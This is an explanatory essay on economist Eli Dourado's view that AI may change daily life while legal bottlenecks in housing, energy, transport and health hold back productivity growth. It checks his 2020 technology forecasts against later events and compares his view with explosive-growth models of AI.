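# Eli Dourado on AI, economic growth and regulation

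## Dourado's career, his measure of progress and his forecasts for the 2020s

Eli Dourado is an American economist and investor who writes about why productivity growth in the United States slowed in the 1970s and what could speed it up again. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), he is known mainly for arguing in 2023 that AI might transform daily life and still do little for economic growth, because law and politics hold back industries such as housing and health care. Before making that argument, he had worked on aviation, energy and telecommunications policy, and he used one statistic, total factor productivity, to judge whether a technology matters.

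Dourado has a PhD in economics from George Mason University. He was a senior research fellow at the university's Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, and directed its Technology Policy Program. He also advised the State Department on telecommunications and, according to his Astera staff page, *Eli Dourado*, "derailed an international treaty" in that role. He then became the first policy hire at Boom Supersonic, a startup developing a faster-than-sound airliner, and later its head of global policy and communications. He next joined the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, where his subject, according to the center's profile, *Eli Dourado*, was the "hard technology" needed for large increases in growth. After that he was chief economist of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes emerging technologies. By June 2025 he had joined the Astera Institute,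 a philanthropic funder of science and technology, as Head of Strategic Investments. He explained what he hoped to do there in *How we get to an abundant future* (Dourado 2025).

He also invests in the industries he writes about. In an interview with City Journal (2024), he disclosed stakes in Quaise, which is trying to drill very deep geothermal wells by vaporizing rock with millimeter waves; in Ouros, which is working on a denser battery cathode; and in a company that plans to carry cargo across the Pacific by airship. He therefore has a financial interest when he is optimistic about drilling or batteries. In the same interview, he described his politics as "generally libertarian" and, with age, more pragmatic.

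### Total factor productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) is how much output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labor. Economists usually start from a simple production function, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), in which Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, typically around a third. A is TFP. Nobody observes A directly, so economists work out its growth by subtraction:

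g_A = g_Y − αg_K − (1 − α)g_L

Each g is a growth rate. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labor by 1 percent, with α at one third. Extra capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth in output and extra labor for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth, which is how much better the economy has become at turning capital and labor into what people want.

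Dourado prefers this measure to gross domestic product (GDP) per head because a country can raise GDP per head in ways that leave nobody better off. If everyone worked twice as many hours, he told City Journal, GDP would probably rise, but people would lose half their leisure. A country can also build up capital by saving more, but it then consumes less today. TFP growth excludes the effects of extra hours and extra capital. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, similarly prefers TFP as a proxy for technology because GDP per head also changes with capital and education.

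Because total factor productivity is calculated by subtraction, every mistake in measuring output, capital or labor ends up in the result. Charles Hulten's history, *Total Factor Productivity*, repeats an old description of it as a "measure of our ignorance" and discusses two complaints, that the statistics miss improvements in product quality and that they leave out environmental costs. The first complaint is relevant to AI because a cheap or free service can improve enormously while adding very little to recorded output.

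The business cycle distorts the figures too. In a recession, companies tend to keep workers and machines but use them less intensively, so plain TFP falls even though companies still know how to produce as much as before. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a series that corrects for this by estimating changes in workers' effort and in how many hours a week capital is used. Dourado charts the series on his web page *Total Factor Productivity* and says he relies on it because no other US estimate is both quarterly and adjusted for the cycle. The correction can be large. In the four quarters to mid-2026, plain TFP grew by 1.1 percent while the utilization-adjusted version fell by about 0.4 percent, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*.

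On this measure, the American economy has had two good periods in the past century, which Dourado dates from about 1920 to 1973 and from about 1995 to 2005. TFP grew at roughly 2 percent a year in each. He and others call the years since 1973, apart from the second period, the Great Stagnation, a name the economist Tyler Cowen popularized. The slowdown was uneven across industries. Dourado writes on his website that computer manufacturing did very well while health care and construction did terribly.

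### *Notes on technology in the 2020s*

At the end of 2020, several of Dourado's fellow writers on growth thought the stagnation might be ending. He responded with a long blog post, *Notes on technology in the 2020s*, about what would have to happen first. He conceded that any cutoff would be arbitrary, but said the stagnation would be over when utilization-adjusted total factor productivity (TFP) grew by a sustained 2 percent a year. By his figures, that growth had averaged 2.1 percent from 1947 to 1972 and 0.17 percent since 2005. TFP doubles in about 33 years at the earlier rate and in about four centuries at the later one.

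His main claim was that scientific breakthroughs do not raise TFP by themselves, because it "only budges when new technologies are adopted at scale." That generally means turning discoveries into products, which requires building a company, getting past regulators and expanding production. His example was CRISPR, which scientists had worked out how to use for gene editing in 2012. Its discoverers had just won a Nobel Prize, but it had made no meaningful economic contribution because regulators had not approved a single treatment.

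He then went through the technologies he was watching. Some of the dates and prices in the post are his own expectations and others are targets he had heard from companies, so the two should be judged separately.

| Technology | Dourado's own forecast in 2020 | Company target he reported |
|---|---|---|
| CRISPR | Some treatments arrive within a few years, especially for genetic disorders | None |
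| AlphaFold | Drug discovery speeds up, but the public may not feel it until the 2030s | None |
| Driverless cars | "Reasonably confident" of use at scale in the 2020s | None |
| New kinds of geothermal power | More plausible this decade than cheap nuclear power | 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour with existing technology; hundreds of gigawatts by 2030 |
| NuScale's small reactor | Not very competitive on cost | 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour; first plant in 2030 |
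| Boom | The XB-1 test aircraft flies in 2021; supersonic travel has no large effect before 2030 | First full-scale airliner by 2026 |
| SpaceX's Starship | A person stands on Mars by the end of March 2030 (a bet, at odds) | Launch at about $10 per kilogram; people aboard by 2023 |
| Augmented-reality glasses | As widespread by mid-decade as smartwatches were in 2020 | None |

Dourado wrote that TFP growth would almost certainly exceed 2 percent if Americans cured diseases, got cheap clean power and deployed new transportation and building methods. He did not predict that it would reach 2 percent, because "we might not do these things."

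### The forecasts against the record

Dourado's medical forecasts have held up best. In December 2023 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Casgevy for sickle cell disease, the first CRISPR treatment to reach the American market (Chamberlain, 2023, *U.S.-First Gene Therapies for Sickle Cell Disease Approved by FDA*). Its co-developer Vertex (2026) announced in July 2026 that the agency had extended the approval to patients as young as two. Another CRISPR drug, Intellia's treatment for a rare swelling disorder, has succeeded in a late-stage trial, according to BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy*. Dourado was also right to separate these treatments from economic growth. Casgevy's revenue was $99 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly six times the figure a year earlier, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026).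 A full year at that rate would equal roughly a thousandth of one percent of US GDP.

Drug development based on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has been slow, as he expected. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of that work, had hoped to start human trials of AI-designed drugs by the end of 2025. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion and reported good preclinical results, but its first programs had not yet reached trials. Other companies are further along, but as of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Clinical trials take about a decade and cost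 more than $1 billion on average, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026). A drug that enters trials in 2027 and takes the average time would reach patients well into the 2030s.

Driverless cars are a partial success so far, with three years of the decade left. By March 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in some ten American cities, ten times as many as in May 2024, with just over 3,000 vehicles, according to Claire Yubin Oh at Sherwood News. Waymo (2026) announced in February that it was on track for more than a million a week by the end of the year, and in October it was still opening to new riders and adding vehicles, according to its posts that month. Its rivals were well behind in the spring. Tesla's robotaxis ran only in Austin, most of them with a human safety backstop, according to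 InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that even Waymo's cars depend on several crews of people who step in remotely. Whether this is "at scale" depends on the comparison. Waymo is a real business in some ten cities, but a few thousand cars in a country with more than 280 million registered vehicles cannot do much for national productivity.

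Dourado's ranking of energy technologies was sounder than the numbers he passed on. In November 2023, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities canceled the reactor project he had mentioned because the expected price of its power had risen from 5.8 to 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Regulators had already certified an early version of the design, so they did not stop the project directly, though Dourado would say that they helped make it expensive. He told City Journal that a nuclear company cannot build something cheap in the desert and learn from it, as SpaceX did with its first crude Starship prototype, because even a test reactor needs a full license.

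New kinds of geothermal power have advanced, but on a far smaller scale than the startups talked about. The older industry taps natural hot water near volcanic areas. The startups want to use hot rock almost anywhere, by fracturing it so water can flow between wells, running water through a closed loop of drilled pipe, or drilling much deeper. Fervo, which uses fracturing, connected a pilot plant of about 3.5 megawatts to the Nevada grid in 2023. When Dourado reviewed the field in December 2024, drilling was getting faster and cheaper, but he was still describing experiments, and he named permits on federal land as the main obstacle. The world had only about 16 gigawatts of geothermal capacity of any kind that year. The new kinds cannot reach hundreds of gigawatts by 2030, and immature technology is a good part of the reason, along with permits.

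The aerospace forecasts ran late more because of engineering and money than regulation. Dourado wrote that his former colleagues at Boom would "legitimately fly a supersonic aircraft in 2021." Their test aircraft, the XB-1, first flew in March 2024 and broke the sound barrier in January 2025. Dourado considers the long-standing US ban on civil supersonic flight over land the biggest barrier to the industry. But test aircraft can get special authorization, so the ban does not explain a delay of more than three years. He was more cautious about Boom's airliner, expecting years of certification and slow production after the first one. He later attributed this to the steep rise in complexity with an aircraft's weight and to the billions of dollars a new company has to raise before it sells anything.

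Starship first flew as a complete rocket in April 2023, with nobody aboard, and exploded, ending SpaceX's hope of carrying people that year. Dourado's bet on Mars, with the George Mason economist Robin Hanson, is still open. He was not fully confident when he made it, and Hanson gave him odds. In his scenario, Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, would capture about 3 percent of the world's telecommunications revenue, or $72 billion a year, and SpaceX would spend the money on reaching Mars, launching a crew by January 2029 and landing that September. Practical launch windows come only every 26 months, as Maciej Cegłowski explains in a passage on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, *Manned Mars Mission Miscellanea* (2026). The next window after January 2029 is in 2031, a year after the bet closes, so Dourado has one chance left. In October 2025 users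 of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability that SpaceX lands people on Mars before 2030 at 0.1 percent, a figure shown beside Kostas's question *When will the first tourist land on Mars?* (2022). The difficulty of life support and refueling is enough to explain that low probability, even without regulatory obstacles.

Dourado's clearest miss was his forecast that augmented-reality glasses, which lay digital images over what the wearer sees, would be common by the middle of the decade. Meta didn't start selling its first consumer glasses with a built-in display until September 2025, for $799 and only in the United States. The difficulty is fitting a bright display, a computer and a battery into something light and cheap enough to wear all day, and regulation is a very minor obstacle.

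These causes don't fit well with the conclusion of Dourado's post. He wrote that the science was there, the engineers were willing and the money was mostly available, so the outcome would depend on how much urgency society felt. Yet his forecasts were most accurate in medicine, where he allowed for long approvals, and least accurate for hardware that he expected engineers to finish soon. Eight forecasts are a small sample, and regulation can raise costs even when regulators refuse nothing. Even so, he seems to have given too little weight to technical difficulty.

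### What he expected of machine learning

Dourado wrote little about AI in the post. His section on information technology covers custom chips, cryptocurrency and augmented reality, but not language models. He discussed machine learning under biotechnology, where he took AlphaFold as a sign that the technique was "actually useful." He called most earlier applications toys, apart from driverless cars. AlphaZero excelled at a game, chess, and GPT-3, the OpenAI language model released that year, had "produced some fun demos." He considered AlphaFold different because it was better than people at something that mattered. He expected researchers to apply machine learning widely in other parts of biology, but thought the resulting products would take a long time.

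Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on a descendant of GPT-3, and language models became the center of the industry. Dourado had badly underestimated how quickly they would reach the public. He still expected even an impressive capability to add little to productivity until companies could turn it into products across the economy, and in 2023 he applied this view to AI as a whole.

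## The argument that AI could change everything except the economy

Dourado's January 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI* starts from the economist Robert Solow's 1987 joke that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Dourado thinks the joke still holds. The commercial internet and the smartphone have arrived since then, but TFP has grown slowly for most of that time. He couldn't imagine doing his own job without search engines, Wikipedia and shared documents, and from his own experience he would have guessed that productivity was soaring. He concluded that a technology can transform people's days while doing little for growth, and asked whether AI would be the next example.

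Dourado already used GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and expected AI models to keep improving. His caution about AI's economic effects came from his experience with the web. He told Will Jarvis, in episode 137 of the podcast *Narratives*, that he had got onto the web as a teenager, expected it to change the world, and watched it do so without delivering much growth. He suggested that many AI enthusiasts are too young to have had that disappointment.

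The internet supports Dourado's argument less clearly than he suggests. He attributes the productivity boom of 1995 to 2005, "arguably," to the opening of China's economy. But China joined the World Trade Organization only at the end of 2001, six years into the boom. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two thirds of the late-1990s acceleration in labor productivity to making and using computers. According to Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, labor productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half its 1995–2004 rate. If computers caused most of the boom, they raised growth for about a decade before stagnation returned. The same result from AI would disappoint its promoters but would still be a substantial gain.

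### Four industries with other problems

Dourado judges a technology one industry at a time, because it is harder to be vague about AI's effect on housing than about its effect on "the economy." He begins with big industries, since small ones cannot change the total much. In *Eli Dourado AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session held the same month, he said he had chosen his four industries (health, housing, energy and transportation) in 2019. That was before the AI boom, and he was looking for ways to speed up progress in general.

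Dourado blamed high housing costs in big cities on rules about what people may build. Those rules come out of local politics, which he described as a matter of trust, relationships and beating the other side. The internet may have helped advocates of building organize, but he could not see how AI would revolutionize land use. He had once expected the internet to break the power of real estate agents, but in 2023 they were still taking nearly 6 percent of the price of most homes. He was also skeptical of construction robots because they need so much capital.

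Energy companies already use digital tools to find gas and design turbines, and Dourado thought AI might discover better battery materials. The hard part is getting permission to build. A solar farm, a pipeline or a transmission line faces years of reviews, opposition and lawsuits. If a project takes one year to design and five to approve, software that designs it instantly shortens the wait by only a sixth.

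His transportation examples mostly concern laws and public works. The Biden administration opposed letting railroads cut freight train crews by even one person, supersonic flight over land had been illegal for 50 years, and American subways cost far more to build than most foreign ones. Ride-hailing was a real gain from smartphones, but he considered it small compared with these problems.

Dourado saw the most potential for AI in health. A pill that replaces an operation saves the time of a whole surgical team, so cheaper drug development would raise productivity directly. But he cited figures from the medical news site STAT showing that the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and he blamed most of the increase on the industry's own dysfunction. In a 2024 interview with the Niskanen Center, he added that finding candidate molecules, which AI does well,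 is not what limits drug development.

In each case he describes a bottleneck, a part of the economy that improves slowly, is hard to replace, and so limits what progress elsewhere can add. He thinks AI could help a great deal if Americans do the political work of removing these obstacles, but otherwise he expects the Great Stagnation to continue however good the models become.

### Why media adds so little

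Dourado was sure that AI would disrupt media. Nobody needs an environmental review to start a newsletter, and the First Amendment keeps the industry open to anyone. He expected AI-written newsletters, virtual celebrities and films generated by algorithms.

Dourado doubted that people would gain much from AI giving them more to watch and read. As a child in Portugal in the late 1980s he had two television channels, and he guessed that he now had a million times as much to watch and read. That increase had changed his life, but another of the same size might not, because his problem was already deciding what to ignore. He also thought language models wrote more easily than they edited and could not pick out their own best work.

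His other reason is size: media is perhaps 2 percent of the world economy. A sector's contribution to TFP growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own productivity growth:

contribution ≈ share × sector productivity growth

Dourado does not do this calculation himself, so the one here is only an illustration. If media companies doubled their productivity in ten years, it would grow by about 7.2 percent a year. Two percent of 7.2 is 0.14, so TFP growth for the whole economy would rise by 0.14 percentage points. Dourado wants TFP growth of 2 percent, and he told the Niskanen Center that the rate since 2005 has been 0.3 percent. Media productivity would have to grow by about 85 percent a year to close that gap alone, or by about 92 percent a year if the starting rate is the 0.17 percent in his 2020 post. After a decade of 85 percent annual growth, the industry would be about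 470 times as productive.

| Sector | Rough share of the economy | Added to yearly TFP growth if the sector doubles its productivity in ten years | Yearly sector growth needed to lift TFP growth from 0.3 to 2 percent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | 2% | 0.14 points | 85% |
| Housing | 16% | 1.1 points | 11% |
| Health | 18% | 1.3 points | 9% |

Housing's share falls within Dourado's range of 15 to 18 percent. Much of it is rent on existing buildings, including the rent that statisticians estimate for homeowners, so even a revolution in construction would take decades to have its full effect.

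The rule is reliable only for small changes, because an industry's share of the economy can change as it becomes more productive. Its prices tend to fall, and unless customers buy much more, it makes up less of total spending, while industries that do not improve make up more. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses it to explain why cheap televisions have done so little to offset expensive health care and education. A very large improvement in media would shrink media's share of the economy, so the next improvement could add less.

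### What has changed in the four industries

Lawyers and legislators have done far more than software to change housing. In October 2023 a Missouri jury found that the National Association of Realtors and several brokerages had conspired to keep agents' commissions high. The association settled, and in August 2024 it barred agents from advertising the buyer's agent's fee in the shared databases where they list homes. Even that has had little effect on commissions. The brokerage Redfin found that buyers' agents earned about 2.4 percent of the sale price both around the time of the change and a year later.

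On land use, California exempted most new housing in built-up areas from its environmental review law in June 2025, and that October it legalized taller apartment buildings near major transit stops. Campaigners had worked for years to get such laws. AI plays a smaller role by helping to process applications. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, officials brought in software from the company Archistar to check building plans against local codes. The software can speed up a permit for a house that the rules already allow, but it cannot make an apartment block legal on a street zoned for houses.

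Federal agencies are using AI in a similar way on energy projects. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built PermitAI, a set of tools that search old environmental reviews and help officials sort public comments. These tools can save officials months of reading and drafting, but officials still have to decide whether to approve the project, and opponents can still sue.

Transportation fits Dourado's argument less well, because driverless taxis work. Waymo was providing half a million paid rides a week in the spring of 2026, which required AI that could handle city traffic. Changing the law could not have replaced that AI. Dourado had been reasonably confident about driverless cars in 2020, but his 2023 essay mentioned automated vehicles only to complain about the train crews. The Federal Railroad Administration made crews of at least two the general rule in April 2024. His point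 about permission does apply to where driverless taxis can operate. California, Arizona and Texas let them carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, while New York's law still required a human driver when Waymo began testing there in 2025.

The move to end the supersonic ban involved both technology and politics. In January 2025, Boom's test aircraft broke the sound barrier without an audible boom reaching the ground, by flying at a speed and height where the atmosphere bends the sound upward. The flight weakened the main reason for the ban, and in June President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it and write a noise standard instead. AI had no obvious part in the flight or the order. There has been no comparable progress on the cost of subways or high-speed rail.

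In health, the evidence on drugs supports Dourado's argument. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease, and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in June 2025, those on the highest dose gained about 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. Insilico had picked the molecule in around 18 months, but by the time the results were published, more than three years had passed since the first volunteers took it, and the drug still needed a larger trial. Regulators have begun to allow AI in the trials themselves. In December 2025, the Food and Drug Administration qualified a tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies, though this reduces only one of the many costs of a trial.

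Medical care may change sooner than drug development. Dourado told the Niskanen Center that health was the industry where AI could clearly have the biggest effect, by answering patients' questions, cutting doctors' paperwork and replacing some doctors. AI has reduced paperwork only modestly so far. In a randomized trial at UCLA, one AI note-taking product cut the time doctors spent on notes by about a tenth, and another made no clear difference. Replacing doctors is mainly a legal question. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions, with physicians reviewing only the early cases. Other states could copy it, but Dourado has reason to doubt that they will do so quickly. During the pandemic, states let doctors treat patients by video across state lines, then banned it again afterward, which he blames on doctors protecting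 their incomes.

So AI has removed a real constraint in one of the four industries, driving, and slightly eased constraints in the others. Political changes have eased more of them, though often with little result so far.

### The rest of the economy

Dourado admits that he covers "only four industries," and this is the biggest gap in his case. Even on the generous assumptions that the four make up half the economy and that AI does nothing for them, TFP would grow by 2 percent a year if the other half improved by 4 percent. Four percent is fast, but the other half includes software, finance, law, retail and most office work, where AI needs no planning permission. His list also leaves out the industry that makes the AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms that build AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the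 software industry's output, though the effect on national productivity appears small so far.

Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 to forecast AI's effect on TFP but got very different answers, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces to the numbers they put into it.

Dourado has two possible replies. One, which he gave Jarvis, is that much of the writing AI could take over is pointless to begin with. If one person uses AI to turn a few facts into a long application, and another uses it to condense the application again, both would be better off just exchanging the facts. This describes some offices fairly well, but not programming or accounting, where the customer wants the result.

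The better reply is the Baumol effect. Suppose the same economy starts out split evenly between a sector that improves by 4 percent a year and one that does not improve, and people keep consuming the two in fixed proportions. After 20 years, falling prices would have cut the improving sector to about 31 percent of spending, so its 4 percent improvement would add only about 1.25 points to growth. Dourado's four industries would therefore gradually slow a boom rather than prevent it, and they would matter more the better AI did elsewhere. Charles Jones reaches a similar position in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he expects "weak links" to slow the gains. He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Unlike Dourado, he stresses that growth may well accelerate anyway.

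### Free services and missing output

Another objection is that the statistics miss much of what digital technology provides. Search engines are free to use, so they enter GDP mostly through advertising. When Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans in 2017 how much they would need to be paid to give up search engines for a year, the median answer was about $17,500. People may overstate such amounts, but no plausible correction brings them down to what the national accounts record. Chatbots could widen the gap, because if one replaces a paid tutor, the student is better off but measured output may fall.

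Dourado does not think unmeasured gains explain the productivity slowdown. In an interview at the Niskanen Center, he agreed with Brink Lindsey that statisticians have always missed a lot. Lindsey's example was the rise in life expectancy between 1900 and 1950, which by one calculation was worth about as much to Americans as all the measured growth of the period. Unmeasured gains could explain a slowdown only if they had grown. Syverson tested that idea in 2017 and found evidence against it. Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, regardless of how heavily they used information technology, and estimates of the internet's hidden benefits fell far short of the roughly $3 trillion a year in output that the United States had lost to the slowdown.

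That settles fairly well whether the internet explains the slowdown, but it does not show that free services are worth little. Dourado himself calls the growth in content life-changing. When he writes that AI might change everything except the economy, he means the measured economy. Someone who gets good medical advice from a free chatbot benefits from it whether or not TFP rises.

### AI and the politics of the bottlenecks

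AI might also help with the political work. It can draft model laws, summarize a zoning code or write letters in favor of a housing project, but opponents can use it too. In 2025 a British service called Objector began selling AI-written objections to planning applications. AI probably helps objectors more than supporters when a project needs many approvals and one successful objection can stop it.

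Dourado has suggested a more promising route, in which AI might make the country's self-made obstacles "especially apparent" by doing well in industries that are free of them. He raised this in the *AMA* when a participant asked whether law simply takes time to catch up with technology. He disagreed, saying the country was holding back productivity with "clown stuff" that had nothing to do with AI. Driverless taxis are a possible example of the contrast, since New Yorkers can now ride in them in other states and ask why they can't at home. But voters have put up with visible differences in housing costs for decades, so they may not remove an obstacle even when they notice it.

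### How far he would take the argument

Dourado's skepticism depended partly on the kind of AI he expected. In the same session he said there was "no real cognition" inside ChatGPT and estimated that matching the human brain would take a couple of decades. Asked to choose between a magic button for ideal laws and one for huge scientific breakthroughs, including "benevolent AI," under the laws of the day, he chose the breakthroughs. He thought benevolent AI would progress rapidly because no agency existed to regulate it, and that cures for cancer and aging would get through the approval process in several years. He valued the ideal laws at ten years or more of research breakthroughs, but his choice is still hard to square with the idea that technology is useless until politics improves. The essay makes most sense as a claim about AI as a tool, like the computer or the smartphone. AI capabilities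 have since advanced much faster than he expected, but even Moll and Imas (2026), who are "extremely bullish" on AI, consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* That is far below what many in the industry predict, though far above the stagnation Dourado feared.

He ended the essay with his own reason for doubt. As a teenager, he watched a clip of a surfer on an early Windows 98 video player over a dial-up modem. It ran at about one frame per second, and he decided that online video would never work. Processors and connections soon became fast enough that it did, and he often thinks of this mistake when he makes predictions. But he added that he would have been right if he had said only that online video would not contribute meaningfully to growth. That is plausible for entertainment, where streaming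 largely replaced broadcasting and rented films, but less certain for video calls, which kept many offices running in 2020.

His later remarks are milder in tone but reach much the same conclusion. In early 2023 he told Jarvis that AI's effect on physical industries over the next five years would probably be minimal, though it need not be if the country stopped sabotaging them. By 2024 he called health a clear opportunity but asked whether anyone would take it. In August 2025, after he had moved to Astera, he was still discussing why AI "might not automatically solve our productivity problems," according to the show notes in Metacast's *Reviving Forgotten Technologies* (2025). The notes also list complacency among his concerns about AI. He had raised the same worry with Jarvis, saying that people who expect the models to produce growth by themselves may stop working on the permits, zoning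 rules and clinical trials that stand in its way.

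## Explosive-growth models and the evidence so far

Dourado asks how much AI can do for industries that law and politics hold back. Some growth theorists and AI forecasters ask what would happen if AI and robots could do nearly all the work that people do now. Several of them think growth could become explosive, with world output rising by about 30 percent a year and doubling in less than three years. Dourado does not seem to have debated any of them directly, so any comparison has to rely on their separate writings. He focuses on productivity in the United States, while they forecast world output.

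### Why AI might make growth explosive

The argument for explosive growth starts with long-run history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites estimates that annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. He explains the acceleration by a loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Ideas matter so much because any number of factories can use the same idea at once, but not the same machine or worker.

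The loop broke in rich countries around 1880 because families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. If AI and robots could replace workers, companies could reinvest their output in more AI and robots. Some of these would do research, which would start the loop again.

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and at least a one in three chance that such AI would make growth explosive. Without such AI, he leaned toward slower growth than today's, because ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers will rise more slowly. By that reasoning, the reforms Dourado wants would raise output but could not keep growth high forever.

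Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the loop into equations:

Y = A × K^β

(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

Y is output, A is technology and K is capital, which now includes AI workers. I is investment in research, and λ and φ describe how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. The assumed value of λ/φ for the American economy is about 0.32, so 1 percent more research eventually raises technology by about a third of a percent. If copying every factory and every worker doubles output, β is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Growth would still accelerate with β just above 0.68. When labor is human and fixed in number, β is only capital's share of about one third, so the sum is about 0.65 and growth does not accelerate.

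They also found that growth could pass 30 percent a year without any new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimated that the computing to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow at that rate. If the brain does ten times as much computing, which is within the range of expert estimates, growth would not pass 30 percent at 2023 prices. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots. They thought widespread automation followed by explosive growth was about as likely as not this century.

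The most detailed of the three models is *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In the model, investment in chips and research produces computing power, computing power lets AI do a growing share of tasks, and the resulting output pays for more investment. A single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize what people can consume over time. During automation, growth runs at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3 percent.

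Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent. When they added uncertain investors, research whose benefits leak to competitors, and workers who cannot change jobs, growth was still 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated.

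Potlogea and Ho do not take GATE's numbers literally. By default, the model projects that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and its planner would invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025. GATE also assumes that software can replace any worker without a robot. But the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), notes that the model leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, which could make its estimates too low. The model has no licensing boards or planning offices. Potlogea and Ho mention expected regulatory barriers only as one possible reason why real investors spend so much less than the planner would.

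### How much a bottleneck matters

A small example shows where Dourado and the modelers part ways. Suppose the economy combines two things people want:

Y = (0.5A^ρ + 0.5B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A is output that AI can produce, and B is output from a bottleneck such as housing. The number ρ describes how easily one replaces the other. A positive ρ means people will readily accept more of A in place of B, and a negative ρ means they need both. A and B both start at 1, so Y does too. The table shows Y when AI multiplies A and B stays at 1.

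| Automated output A | Y if ρ = −1 | Y if ρ = −0.65 | Y if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.7 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2.9 | No limit |

With ρ at −1, unlimited automated output only doubles total output. The Gradient makes the same point with a hypothetical economy that produces only essays and buildings, where writing a hundred times faster might only double the economy's size. It counts Dourado among the skeptics who expect such bottlenecks to prevent a growth revolution.

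The limit depends on B, so if AI also helps to double the supply of housing, Y can reach 4 with ρ at −1. This is why GATE can produce such fast growth even though its default ρ is −0.65. In GATE, AI keeps taking over more tasks, and in the default version the people it replaces move to the tasks that are left.

Erdil and Besiroglu make the same assumption about workers, and much of their most striking number depends on it. They suppose that AI can do 90 percent of tasks almost for free. If f is the share of tasks it cannot do, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), which is 100 when f is 0.1 and ρ is −1. Removing the cost of the automated tasks raises output tenfold, and moving all workers into the remaining tasks raises it tenfold again. The second increase is reasonable if the remaining work is nursing or plumbing, but if it is waiting for a permit, ten times as many applicants will not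 make the permit arrive sooner. Output would then rise only tenfold, which over 20 years is about 12 percent a year instead of 26 percent.

But even in the version of the example that best supports Dourado's argument, where half the economy never improves and the rest becomes free, output still doubles. If that takes 20 years, growth is 3.5 percent a year, well above the 2 percent he set as the end of the Great Stagnation, but if it takes 50 years, growth is only 1.4 percent. A fixed bottleneck therefore rules out lasting explosive growth, but whether the stagnation continues depends on how quickly AI improves the rest of the economy.

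### Legal and technical bottlenecks

Dourado's bottlenecks are mostly legal, so legislatures can remove most of them by repealing laws, unlike physical limits such as a copper shortage or the time a crop takes to grow. Davidson expected enormous incentives to remove obstacles and added that only one country would need to do so. Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation of AI was unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They compared it to nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, and to England's ban on exporting textile machinery, which smugglers evaded for decades until Parliament abandoned it.

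These comparisons work better for goods that can cross borders. If one country makes it hard to build factories or data centers, another can build them and sell the output. But nobody can import land for a house in San Francisco, and a drug tested abroad still needs American approval before American patients can buy it. World output could therefore grow very fast while the industries Dourado worries about grew slowly in the United States. Large gains also don't guarantee reform, since the homeowners who block an apartment building are rarely the people who would live in it.

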